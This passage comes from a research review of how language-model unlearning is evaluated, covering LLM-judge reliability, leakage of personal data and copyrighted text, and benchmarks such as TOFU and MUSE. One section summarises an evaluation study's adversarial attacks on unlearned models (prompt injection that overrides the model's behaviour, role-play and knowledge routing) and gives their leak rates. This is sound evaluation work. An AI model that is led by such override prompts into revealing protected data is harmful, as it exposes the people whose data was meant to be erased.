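*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its benchmark tests assistants that store facts about a user in an external memory, without changing the model's parameters. The user asks the assistant to forget something, such as a field of study, and later questions check whether it is gone.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, judged the answers. One person graded 100 of them without seeing its verdicts and agreed on 98, and the two disagreements went in opposite directions. The judge had marked 54 of the 100 correct and 46 incorrect, so chance agreement would have been about 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.96. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate is likely between about 93% and 99.8%.

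Several things make this task easier than judging TOFU answers:

- The protected value is usually short and definite, such as "applied mathematics". A TOFU answer may contain several facts, and a model can reveal some of them and get others wrong.
- A rubric written for the individual question can spell out what counts. The person saw the same rubric, so the two were applying the same rules.
- An assistant that cannot find a fact in its memory will often just report that the information is unavailable. An unlearned model more often invents a plausible alternative, which is what fooled the judge in Gupta and colleagues' audit.

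The 98% agreement also covers questions about facts that the assistant should still know, where the judge only has to confirm that the right value appears. Xie and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the questions about forgotten facts.

### Second opinions from other models

Human judging is slow and expensive, so many researchers check one judge against another. Cong and colleagues used their Qwen judge this way. Their method's forget rate was 0.88 according to the Qwen judge and 0.89 by their main measure. For the model before unlearning, the rates were 0.05 and 0.02, respectively.

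The two measures gave similar totals but may have flagged different answers. If both covered the 200 questions in the main test, the first found 22 facts still present and the second found 24, so they could disagree on as many as 46 answers. Cong and colleagues also ran the second judge only on their own method and the original model, so its results do not confirm that their method beats the others.

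*MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, shows how a grader's errors can cancel out in an average. Two doctoral students and GPT-4o graded the same answers in ten groups, using the same instructions. The students' average score was 0.137 and GPT-4o's was 0.136. But within single groups, GPT-4o scored up to 0.07 below the students or 0.06 above them, and in one group it gave 0.07 where they gave 0.01. GPT-4o was therefore reliable here for estimating the overall average, but not for comparing groups.

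Agreement on individual answers is a better test. *REDaCT* (2026), which presents an unlearning method for reasoning models, compares the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o assigned to 100 answers to TOFU questions. The two models assigned the same label, out of four, to 94% of the answers (kappa 0.91).

Other comparisons are less encouraging. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to unlearn, had three open-weight models grade the same answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it works with more than two graders. Alpha was only 0.66 for leakage. When a person blindly checked 192 TOFU facts for *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), kappa was 0.64 overall but 0.86 for full leaks, which suggests that partial leaks account for much of the disagreement.

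As with the labels on training text, two models can have a high kappa and still share mistakes, which only a comparison with people's verdicts can reveal.

Cong and colleagues compared one of their graders with human labels. Their verifier, which decides whether a replacement answer is safe to train on, agreed with the human labels on 97 of 100 TOFU examples. Its accuracy was 94% with paraphrased questions and also with adversarial prompts. However, they do not report how many of the examples were leaks. If only three of the 100 were, a verifier that never flagged anything would also score 97%.

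### When one model builds the data and grades the result

GPT-4o wrote and checked the replacement answers in Cong and colleagues' training data, and it also graded the finished models for fluency and relevance. It may rate models trained on its own phrasing higher than other judges would, and the human ratings in the same paper give some reason for concern.

On questions about the forget set, GPT-4o rated Cong and colleagues' method more than a point higher than ReLearn for fluency, on a scale of 1 to 5. Three people who rated a smaller sample out of 3 gave the two methods almost the same fluency scores, 2.88 and 2.86. For relevance, GPT-4o scored Cong and colleagues' method higher, by 4.20 to 3.63, but the people scored ReLearn slightly higher, by 2.90 to 2.86.

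GPT-4o may have favoured its own style, but that is only one explanation. The human raters used a coarser scale and saw only 50 forget-set questions. GPT-4o was also instructed to mark down generic refusals but not answers that merely left out the sensitive fact, which are what Cong and colleagues' method aims to produce. On the retain set, the human raters clearly preferred that method too.

Using Qwen as the judge removes this particular overlap for leakage, because Qwen comes from a different company and was not used to build the data. The fluency and relevance scores were not checked this way.

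The memory benchmark has a similar overlap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged every answer, including those from assistants that ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One of these assistants got the best overall score, 31.0 out of 100, while the best score with an OpenAI model was 23.1. DeepSeek's model may be better at the task, or it may score its own answers too generously. Xie and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the human check separately for each underlying model.

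### Correcting a leak rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it. Let s be the share of real leaks that the judge catches and f the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. If the true leak rate is t, the judge will report

observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge catches 95% of leaks, wrongly flags 10% of clean answers and flags 12% of all answers. The true leak rate is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 2.4%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 24 are real leaks, and the judge catches 22 of them. It also flags 98 of the 976 clean answers, so about four out of five flagged answers are false alarms.

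The correction matters most when leaks are rare, as they are after successful unlearning. With the same judge, an observed leak rate of 50% corrects to 47%, a difference too small to matter to most readers.

The formula also requires precise error rates. An evaluator who finds 10 false alarms among 100 clean answers can conclude only that the false-alarm rate is probably between 5% and 18%. If it is 5%, the observed rate of 12% would mean a true rate of nearly 8%. If it is above 12%, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could explain everything the judge flagged.

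The ten answers from Gupta and colleagues' audit are no use for correcting a reported leakage rate for the judge's errors. The judge caught five of the six real leaks and wrongly flagged two of the four clean answers. Correcting the 84.3% they report for RMU under adversarial prompts with these error rates would give 103%.

A judge's error rate on one model's answers may not hold for another's. The judge will rarely flag "No idea" by mistake, but it may often flag a fluent sentence that names the wrong profession. If two models have forgotten equally well, but one refuses to answer and the other makes things up, the second will get more false alarms and look worse. To compare them fairly, someone has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model.

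A simpler approach is to have a person read a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged and another of those that it passed. If the judge flagged 12% of all answers, and the person finds leaks in 20% of the flagged sample and none of the passed sample, the estimated leakage rate is 0.12 × 0.20, or 2.4%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of s and f, but the result applies only to the model that produced the sampled answers.

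### Why a model that never saw the content needs judging too

Even a perfect judge cannot tell whether a model remembered a fact or guessed it. The highest score in Gupta and colleagues' audit, 0.953, went to an answer stating that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male. The judge and the person both labeled it a clear leak, which was correct under their rules. But a model never trained on TOFU would probably give the same answer from the name alone.

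Singh and colleagues criticize TOFU for including many yes-or-no questions, such as whether an author has received international recognition. A model guessing at random gets half of these right. If it guessed independently on each of 15 phrasings of a question, it would almost certainly be right at least once, and the fact would then count as remembered under the worst-case rule. Singh and colleagues used questions whose answers are hard to guess, partly for this reason. The Llama models they tested learned the answers from ordinary training data, so no retrained reference model was available.

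Where a reference model exists, the evaluator can give its answers to the same judge with the same rubric. Any of the reference model's answers that the judge flags is either a lucky guess or a false alarm. If the judge flags 12% of the updated model's answers and 11% of the reference model's, almost all of the 12% is unrelated to memory. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the false alarms cancel, and the corrected gap is 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2 percentage points.

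The memory benchmark has a control for the opposite problem, where poor memory looks like successful deletion. Xie and colleagues ran each conversation a second time without the request to forget, and an assistant gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could still answer the question about it in that version. One system they tested answered only 22% of such questions correctly without the request.

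Gupta and colleagues report leak rates of 73% to 84% for their updated models and 87.5% for the model before unlearning. They don't report a rate for a model that was never trained on the TOFU authors. Some of the leaks are certainly real, because the answers repeat whole reference sentences, but the share that comes from guesses and false alarms is unknown. They could have measured that share by testing the original Llama model, from before the TOFU fine-tuning, on the same 40 questions with the same eight kinds of prompt, which would have taken 320 more answers.

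## Do names and personal facts survive?

European regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store none. On this view, people can demand the erasure of what a chatbot outputs about them, but their rights do not extend to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

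An evaluator who applies this standard has to try determined attacks as well as ordinary questions. Even a good result may not settle the legal question. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* finds fundamental mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people hope they will achieve in law and policy.

### Adversarial questions about two authors

Gupta and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, about all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's parameters: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a variant of NPO that also rewards plausible wrong answers. The other two add to the prompt instead. ICUL adds worked examples, and SPUL adds a short series of trained numerical inputs.

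The last column of the table gives the share of answers to adversarial questions that the judge counted as leaks, on the 1% split.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% split | Forget quality, 10% split | Leaks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | |
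| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | |

The researchers left ICUL and SPUL out of their attacks because the two methods' forget quality collapsed on the larger splits. Much of that collapse comes from the sample size, since the test behind forget quality can detect much smaller differences with 400 questions than with 40. By the standard large-sample formula, the gap between SPUL and the retrained reference model shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14. The methods that change parameters came closer to the reference, but there is no sign that the prompt-based ones got worse as the forget set grew.

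For the attacks, a second language model wrote adversarial versions of the 40 questions and reworked those that failed. The eight kinds of question fall into four categories:

- **Prompt injection** tries to override the model's usual behavior and was the most effective, with leaks in 86.6% of answers on average.
- **Role-playing** asks the model to answer as someone else. It averaged 80.0%.
- **Knowledge routing** has the model complete a text that is missing the answer. It also averaged 80.0%, but reached 95.0% against RMU.
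- **Rephrasing** averaged 70.3%. Its multiple-choice version produced the fewest leaks, between 45.0% and 70.0% depending on the method.

Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Of the four methods the researchers attacked, RMU did worst on both measures. The other three are too close to rank, since each percentage comes from 320 answers to only 40 different questions.

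### Is 73% a lot?

The adversarial wording may not cause the high leak rates. The "direct" category of rephrasings adds very little to the original question, yet 77.5% to 82.5% of the answers contained leaks. Gupta and colleagues do not report how the same judge scores answers to the unmodified questions. If it flagged about 75% of those too, the contrast with forget quality would come from using a different measure, and the attacks would have added almost nothing.

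Reworking failed questions biases the results, just as taking the worst case over many phrasings does. The model gets another try whenever the judge's score is low, so false alarms accumulate along with real leaks.

The correct answer in the paper's main example may be a guess. After unlearning with SimNPO, which achieved a forget quality of 0.999, the model correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The answer matches the reference word for word, which suggests that the model retained it from training, but a model not trained on any text about him could easily guess the city from his surname.

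The missing control, a model never trained on these authors, could change the conclusion. If the judge flagged 10% of that model's answers, NPO's model would have kept 81% of the leakage that training on TOFU added, since (72.8 − 10) / (87.5 − 10) = 0.81. If the judge flagged 70%, NPO's model would have kept only 16%.

Even the 87.5% figure is slightly uncertain. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the "unprotected base model" without identifying which version they tested. In context, they almost certainly mean the model that had learned all the authors, but elsewhere they use "base" for Llama before it was trained on TOFU. If they tested that model, 87.5% would be the rate for a model with nothing to forget, and the attacks would show no surviving knowledge.

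They also compared which questions leaked under each method. The judge's scores for the same question and kind of attack barely correlated between methods (coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29). The researchers conclude that different questions leak under different methods. Much of the variation may instead come from the wording of each attack or from the judge's errors. Facts that were still in the model should tend to leak under every method.

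None of this means that the models forgot, since some answers reproduced long reference sentences that nobody could guess.

### Questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also had the 40 questions translated into seven languages. Of the 280 translations, 279 passed a quality check, and each of the four updated models answered all 279. Only 33 of the 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The researchers conclude that plain questions in other languages expose much less than adversarial ones in English.

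This comparison also uses a different measure. An answer counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3, and the paper does not mention translating the answers back into English before scoring them. If the answers were not translated, the rate means very little. The German sentence "Der Vater von Hsiao Yun-Hwa ist Bauingenieur" reveals that her father is a civil engineer, but it shares only her name, two of nine words, with the English reference, so it would score 0.22 and not count as a leak.

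A wrong answer can also count as a leak. The reference answer about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's gender has six words, three of which are his name. A German answer that gave his full name but the wrong gender would score 0.5, enough to count as a leak.

The results fit this explanation. German had a leak rate of 10.0% under all four methods, and Spanish had 5.0%. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which use other scripts, had a rate of zero. A widely used ROUGE program discards every character except the unaccented letters a to z and digits, so an answer written entirely in Arabic script would score zero, whatever it revealed.

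There may also have been little to leak before unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and taught it to Qwen2.5-7B in one language at a time. They scored answers with a multilingual language-inference model and had native speakers check 50 of its outputs per language. Before unlearning, a model taught in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions but only 10 to 15 in the other four languages. Without such a baseline, a low leak rate in German could just mean that the model never learned to answer in German.

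However, the English-taught model could find many of the answers when questioned in another language, but had trouble expressing them in that language. When Xiang and colleagues asked the questions in German but told the model to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. With the other languages, it rose by 27 to 30 points. An evaluator checking whether the facts are gone should therefore vary the language of the answer as well as that of the question.

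The language used for unlearning matters even more. A model taught in German scored 90 on German questions. Unlearning the same facts in German lowered this score by 86 points, while unlearning them in English lowered it by 41 and in Chinese by only 3. If a model learned a person's details from German web pages, a developer who processes an erasure request in English could leave most of them intact and might never discover the failure by asking questions in English.

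### Facts that others give away

Even if a model no longer states a fact in any language, someone may be able to work it out from facts that remain. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. In their introductory example, a model has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

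They represent a model's knowledge as a graph, in which each fact links two things by a relation, such as "Paris", "capital of" and "France". Testing one deleted fact takes four steps:

1. Software looks up the surrounding people, places and organizations in YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia.
2. It asks the updated model about possible links between them, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the choices.
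3. It keeps a link if the model answers "yes" with enough confidence, and continues from there for up to three links.
4. OpenAI's o4-mini receives the resulting network and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly it implies the deleted fact. Its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge.

The confidence measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each of the three choices. H is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly split between two choices. The software discards links with an entropy above 1. Because a model's stated probabilities can be too high or too low, the researchers first adjusted them using 370 true and 370 false facts.

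The effectiveness score is the average fall in the judge's rating, divided by the rating before unlearning. If the rating for a fact drops from 5 to 2, the score is 0.6, and if the fact is completely removed, the score is 1.

Wei and colleagues tested five methods on 200 facts that each of two models already knew. The table shows some of the results. NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference, and SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set while matching it elsewhere. The last column shows how many nearby but irrelevant facts the model still answered as before.

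| Model and method | Score, fact alone | Score, with related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Llama, NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama, NegGrad+ | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| Qwen, NegGrad+ | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

The results depend heavily on settings, which differ between these rows. Including related facts lowered the score by more than 30% in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, method and setting. Some of these percentages are large only because the original score was tiny. For example, a drop from 0.027 to 0.007 is 74%. The median drop was about 0.08 on a scale where 1 is complete removal, so checking only the deleted fact usually overestimates forgetting, but often by a modest amount.

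The table also shows that the highest scores arise when the update damages the facts around the deleted one, leaving little to infer it from. With NegGrad+, the Llama model changed its answers to more than four fifths of the irrelevant facts nearby.

To check the judge, three doctoral students rated the same 50 facts under the same instructions, with varying amounts of supporting evidence hidden. Wei and colleagues found a strong correlation between the students' average ratings and the judge's. When the judge rated a fact higher than the students did, the network often had 50 to 100 links and the students had missed a path through it. When the judge rated a fact lower, it had typically overlooked an inference with several steps. A manual reading of 50 of the judge's explanations found none that relied on outside knowledge.

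The judge, however, knows the deleted fact and only has to rate the evidence for it. In one example, the model no longer confidently linked the firm B+H Architects to Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and that company to the building. These two links support the deleted fact once someone proposes it, but a person who started from them could as easily conclude that the architects had worked on a different building.

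A more basic disagreement is whether such inferences count as a failure. A model retrained without the sentence about Mount Fuji would still contain information about the crater, so it would fail this test even though it exactly meets the usual standard for unlearning. Wei and colleagues want a stronger standard, under which even a determined adversary cannot infer the fact. That makes sense for a secret diagnosis, but it could require a developer to remove a lot of information that nobody asked to erase. The test is also hard to apply to private individuals, because no public collection lists related facts about them.

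### Real email addresses

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real people's personal data from the Enron corpus, a set of about 500,000 emails from employees of the collapsed energy company, which US regulators made public. They extracted pairs that each matched a person with a personal detail, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs and on news articles, and tried 19 unlearning methods.

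They tested each model with direct questions and with questions preceded by a few examples, then tested it again after briefly fine-tuning it on 50 samples. Someone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, and some companies offer fine-tuning as a paid service. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the correct detail when the unlearning covered 20% of the personal data. The last column gives each model's score on questions about the news.

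| Update | Direct | With examples | After fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Random mapping | 30.7 | 38.1 | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, the model gave almost no details when asked directly, but more than half of them after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting and measure it by the gap between the two rates, which exceeded 50 percentage points for 15 of the 19 methods. The gap alone is misleading, because it was already 46 points before any unlearning. Fine-tuning apparently makes the model better at answering this kind of question in general.

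The retrained reference model is a better comparison. Fine-tuning raised its rate only to 13.1%, so most of the 54.3% for gradient ascent must come from details that survived the update. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gradient ascent model went through the 50 samples ten times and the reference model only three. Seven more passes are unlikely to account for the 41-point difference, but they could easily account for the five points between RMU and the reference. RMU may therefore have removed the details almost completely, although it also ruined the model's answers about the news.

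Guessing accounts for part of the reference model's 13.1%, because many email addresses can be worked out from a person's name and employer. Memorization may also contribute, since the Enron emails have circulated online for two decades and Llama may have been trained on them before the experiment.

Random mapping, which trains the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled, doubled the direct leak rate. Training on the question format may have made the true answers easier to retrieve.

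Chen and colleagues compared each model's internal values before and after unlearning to see where the details remained. NPO left the values almost unchanged until layer 24 of 28, whereas RMU changed them substantially by layer 20. The researchers built a method that pulls the later layers back towards their state before the model learned the details. Fine-tuning recovered 34% of the targeted details from a model treated this way, and the model answered news questions as well as the original. The method needs a copy of the model from before it was trained on the data, which a developer is unlikely to have if the details were part of the original training.

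Recovering unlearned information may not require fine-tuning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering targeted information directly from a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token.

### Forgetting people nobody asked about

Chen and colleagues applied the unlearning methods to only part of the personal data, because a developer will rarely find every copy of it. The rest became about as hard to retrieve as the targeted data. After gradient ascent and fine-tuning, the model produced 54.3% of the targeted details and 54.7% of the others.

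They call this a ripple effect and looked for what determines how far it spreads. Whether people had emailed each other made almost no difference, with a correlation of −0.05. The gradient, which is the direction in which training on an example would move the parameters, did matter. For gradient ascent, details whose gradients resembled those of the targeted details were forgotten more thoroughly, with a correlation of 0.73.

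A simple explanation is that every question uses the same template, which asks for a type of detail about a named person. An update that discourages answers to some of these questions will also discourage answers to the others. The text that Chen and colleagues trained the model to keep consisted of news articles, which didn't teach it to continue answering such questions about other people. This weakens their conclusion that selective forgetting is fundamentally impossible.

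In *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) used a retain set that included people similar to those being forgotten. They invented 225 people with details such as phone numbers, bank accounts and illnesses, and removed 20 of them from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The retain set covered another 180, and the last 25 took no part in unlearning. Their method, PERMUtok, garbles the name in a question to train the model to answer as if it could not tell whom the question is about. Afterwards, the model gave 0.5% of the targeted details when asked directly, the same as a retrained model, and still gave over 95% of the details of the 25 people left out of unlearning. Forgetting can thus be fairly selective if the retain set includes similar people.

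Parii and colleagues warn that passing their benchmark does not establish compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the unlearned information, as it did for most methods on the Enron data.

### Names, numbers and occupations

Most types of detail in Parii and colleagues' experiment had a leak rate of zero after PERMUtok, but occupations leaked in 9% of answers, diseases in 6.7% and medical treatments in 6.2%. The researchers suggest that these are harder to remove because they have richer associations. Knowing that someone is a software engineer, for example, also tells you about their education and skills.

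Occupations are also much easier to guess. A model that picked at random from 15 common occupations would be right about 7% of the time. To tell guesses from surviving data, we would need the retrained model's rate for each type of detail, but the paper gives only that model's overall rates. Health insurance numbers leaked in 5.3% of answers, which is stronger evidence of surviving data than the higher figure for occupations because luck cannot plausibly explain it.

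The result is similarly clear for dates and places of birth, which Chen and colleagues tested with 424 questions from TOFU. A model that had never seen the authors answered none correctly before fine-tuning and only 2.1% after it. After gradient ascent, the updated model also answered none correctly, but fine-tuning brought back 26.2% of the targeted details. Because the reference rate is so low, nearly all of these must have survived in the model. Separate results for dates and places, which the paper does not report, would be useful because a surname can suggest a birthplace but not a birthday.

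Usernames and email addresses fall in between. One of the invented people, Lea Viviane Schmid, has the username "leaschmidd5". The retrained model guessed "lea.schmid88" and the unlearned one guessed "lea.v.schmid". Both guesses are wrong, so Parii and colleagues, who used exact matching, correctly counted neither as a leak. Either model might have guessed a more predictable username without having learned it.

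Most of these tests cannot detect whether the model has forgotten a name, because the name is usually part of the question. Reversed questions can, because they start from the personal detail instead. PERMU, the older method on which PERMUtok builds, reduced leaks to 0.2% for direct questions but left them at 12.3% for reversed ones, compared with 1.5% for the retrained model. A model that no longer gives a person's details when asked about them by name can therefore still connect those details to the person.

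## Does copyrighted text survive?

A model can retain a book in three ways. It may reproduce passages word for word, such as a page of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It may also use names and terms that come only from that book, for example by explaining what a muggle is, or answer questions about the plot, such as where Harry grew up.

Copyright mainly protects wording. It does not protect facts or ideas, and a single invented word is usually too short to qualify, though courts sometimes protect well-developed characters and treat detailed retellings as infringement. Newspapers and encyclopedias freely describe the plot of Harry Potter, so a model trained only on those sources would also know it. Yet the best-known attempt to unlearn a copyrighted work tested for names and themes and did not measure copied text.

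### Replacing the distinctive words

Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they explain why gradient ascent was poorly suited to the task. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the last word mostly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". Making "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

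They gave the model something else to predict instead:

1. GPT-4 listed the distinctive expressions in passages from the books and suggested a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The full list had about 1,500 entries.
2. Software put the substitutes into the text and recorded the score that the original model gave to every possible next token.
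3. The researchers trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter. Wherever this copy scored a token higher than the original model had in step 2, the software lowered the token's score by five times the difference.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, using the top-scoring token from step 3 as the right answer at each point.

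The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for Llama's original training. When asked to complete a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the updated model wrote about a talking cat and a dragon.

In the main test, the model completed 300 openings that GPT-4 had written from passages in the books. An answer that named something unique to the books counted five times as much as one that only mentioned wizards or magic, and answers that could have been lucky guesses scored zero. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Eldan and Russinovich don't explain its scale. If they divided the points by 300, the final score means two answers had a magical theme. If they divided by the maximum of 1,500, it could include two answers that named something unique to the books. GPT-4 graded the answers during development, but its grading seemed inaccurate, so the researchers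 checked the final model's answers by hand.

For 30 of the openings, they also sorted the plausible next tokens by hand into generic ones and ones specific to Harry Potter, then added up the probabilities of the specific ones. The average total fell from 0.244 to 0.006. This test can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers, but it covers only one token. For example, after "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. "The" looks generic, but the model could follow it with either "sciences" or "Dark Arts".

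Eldan and Russinovich reported a few leaks themselves. The updated model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult. They point out that none of the leaks required more than Wikipedia-level knowledge. This matters for copyright, but the leaks fit poorly with their claim to have effectively erased the model's ability to "generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

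### An audit with ten questions

The researchers released the model and invited others to look for remnants. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked it ten questions on a 2019 iMac. Some questions used terms that the list of substitutes might have missed, and others described the hero or villain without naming him.

| Term or description | Questions | Answers naming Harry Potter | Near misses |
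|---|---|---|---|
| "muggle" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "he who shall not be named" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "mudblood" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A boy under the stairs, or one who survived a wizard's attack | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model correctly explained that a muggle is a person without magic in the Harry Potter series, but it named Terry Pratchett as the author. It also produced names close to the originals, including a "Harry Harris" series and a villain called Voldemar Grunther.

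Two clear answers are enough to refute a claim of complete erasure, but they are weak evidence of how often the model leaks. Shostack chose the questions by hand, and he got a near miss and a clear leak from two almost identical questions about muggles, so another run could easily have given a different count. He also didn't ask the original Llama the same questions, which would have shown how much the unlearning had achieved. He misremembered two of the phrases, which are "the boy who lived" and "he who must not be named" in the books, and the correct wording might have produced more leaks. The clearest leak came from a later question about a real man called Harry Potter, which Shostack left out of the count. The model replied that the man shared his name with J.K. Rowling's famous character.

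Other tests found the same mixture of surviving knowledge and invented detail. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that the released model could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books. In sample answers from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model names Michael Morpurgo as the author in one reply and denies that the series exists in another. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that it was easy to get facts about the characters after unlearning by asking in Russian.

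Nearly all of this evidence concerns names and facts. The main exception is a well-known Dumbledore line that *Adversarial Compression* elicited with an adversarial prompt. One widely quoted sentence does not show that the model held much of the books' text.

### MUSE separates the wording from the facts

The MUSE benchmark scores copied text separately and has a retrained reference model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from models that had not seen the texts. It trains one copy on both the forget set and the retain set, and a reference copy on the retain set alone. For the News test, both sets contain BBC articles. For the Books test, the forget set contains the Harry Potter novels and the retain set contains articles about them from a fan wiki. The Books test comes close to copyright's distinction between a work's text and facts about it, since the model should lose the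 novels' text but keep the wiki's facts.

The verbatim score uses ROUGE-L to measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real one. The knowledge score applies ROUGE to short answers about the text. The third score, PrivLeak, is the membership inference measure. In MUSE, a strongly negative PrivLeak value means that the forgotten texts still look like training data, and a strongly positive one means that the model now assigns them abnormally low probability.

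Knowing a text's content and remembering its wording still overlap a little. For example, one knowledge question about the novels asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the reference answer is a line of dialogue.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues published results for several methods, including their own, TPO, which unlearns only the words they label as unwanted. All the updates in the table also trained the model on the retain set, and the last column gives the model's knowledge score on that set.

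| Test and update | Verbatim | Knowledge | PrivLeak | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, none | 56.3 | 63.7 | −99.8 | 54.6 |
| News, NPO | 0.0 | 45.0 | 109.6 | 42.4 |
| News, SimNPO | 35.3 | 53.0 | −97.2 | 45.8 |
| News, TPO | 29.4 | 54.7 | −6.1 | 43.7 |
| News, reference | 19.8 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| Books, none | 99.7 | 45.9 | −57.1 | 69.4 |
| Books, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −27.9 | 10.6 |
| Books, SimNPO | 0.0 | 1.6 | −25.8 | 52.7 |
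| Books, TPO | 0.3 | 3.0 | −21.8 | 40.2 |
| Books, reference | 13.9 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.0 |

All three methods stopped the copying from the novels, but they overcorrected. A model that never saw the books scores 13.9 on verbatim memorization, so models that score 0.0 were probably producing gibberish or nothing at all. The SimNPO model scored 0.0 on passages from the novels but still answered many questions about the wiki.

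In the table's News results, NPO removed the articles' wording but left much of the knowledge. MUSE counts this as a failure, but a newspaper that objects only to copying might be satisfied, because copyright doesn't protect the facts in its articles. TPO's model still matched the articles' wording more closely than the reference model did. Zhou and colleagues prefer TPO largely for its PrivLeak score, which measures whether someone can tell that the articles were in the training data. That could matter as evidence in a lawsuit, but it doesn't measure copying.

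A useless model can also get a good PrivLeak score. When Zhou and colleagues ran TPO without the retain set, the model's PrivLeak on News was 2.6, but it scored zero on the retain questions.

In the original MUSE experiments, one method, which Lee and colleagues call "Who's Harry Potter", came close to what a copyright owner might want. It cut the verbatim score for the novels from 99.8 to 18.0, near the reference model's 14.3, and left the knowledge score at 55.7 and the retain score at 63.6. But it only combines the predictions of the original model and a copy trained further on the books. Eldan and Russinovich's full method also substitutes generic terms, so these results don't test it.

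### How far to trust the MUSE scores

The same method can get very different scores in different papers. On News, NPO with training on the retain set had a verbatim score of 1.2 in tests by Lee and colleagues, 0.0 in tests by Zhou and colleagues, and 35 in tests by Wan and colleagues. The benchmark is the same, so the settings must account for most of the difference.

Wan and colleagues also report that their token selection preserved more knowledge of the retain set than earlier methods. But on News, their two versions scored 19 and 20 in their own table, while three of the six older methods scored 25 to 30. They treat zero as the goal for forgetting, and by that standard their method did very well, with a verbatim score of 2 or 3. NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set came closer to the retrained model. Its verbatim score of 17 and knowledge score of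 33 nearly match those of the reference models.

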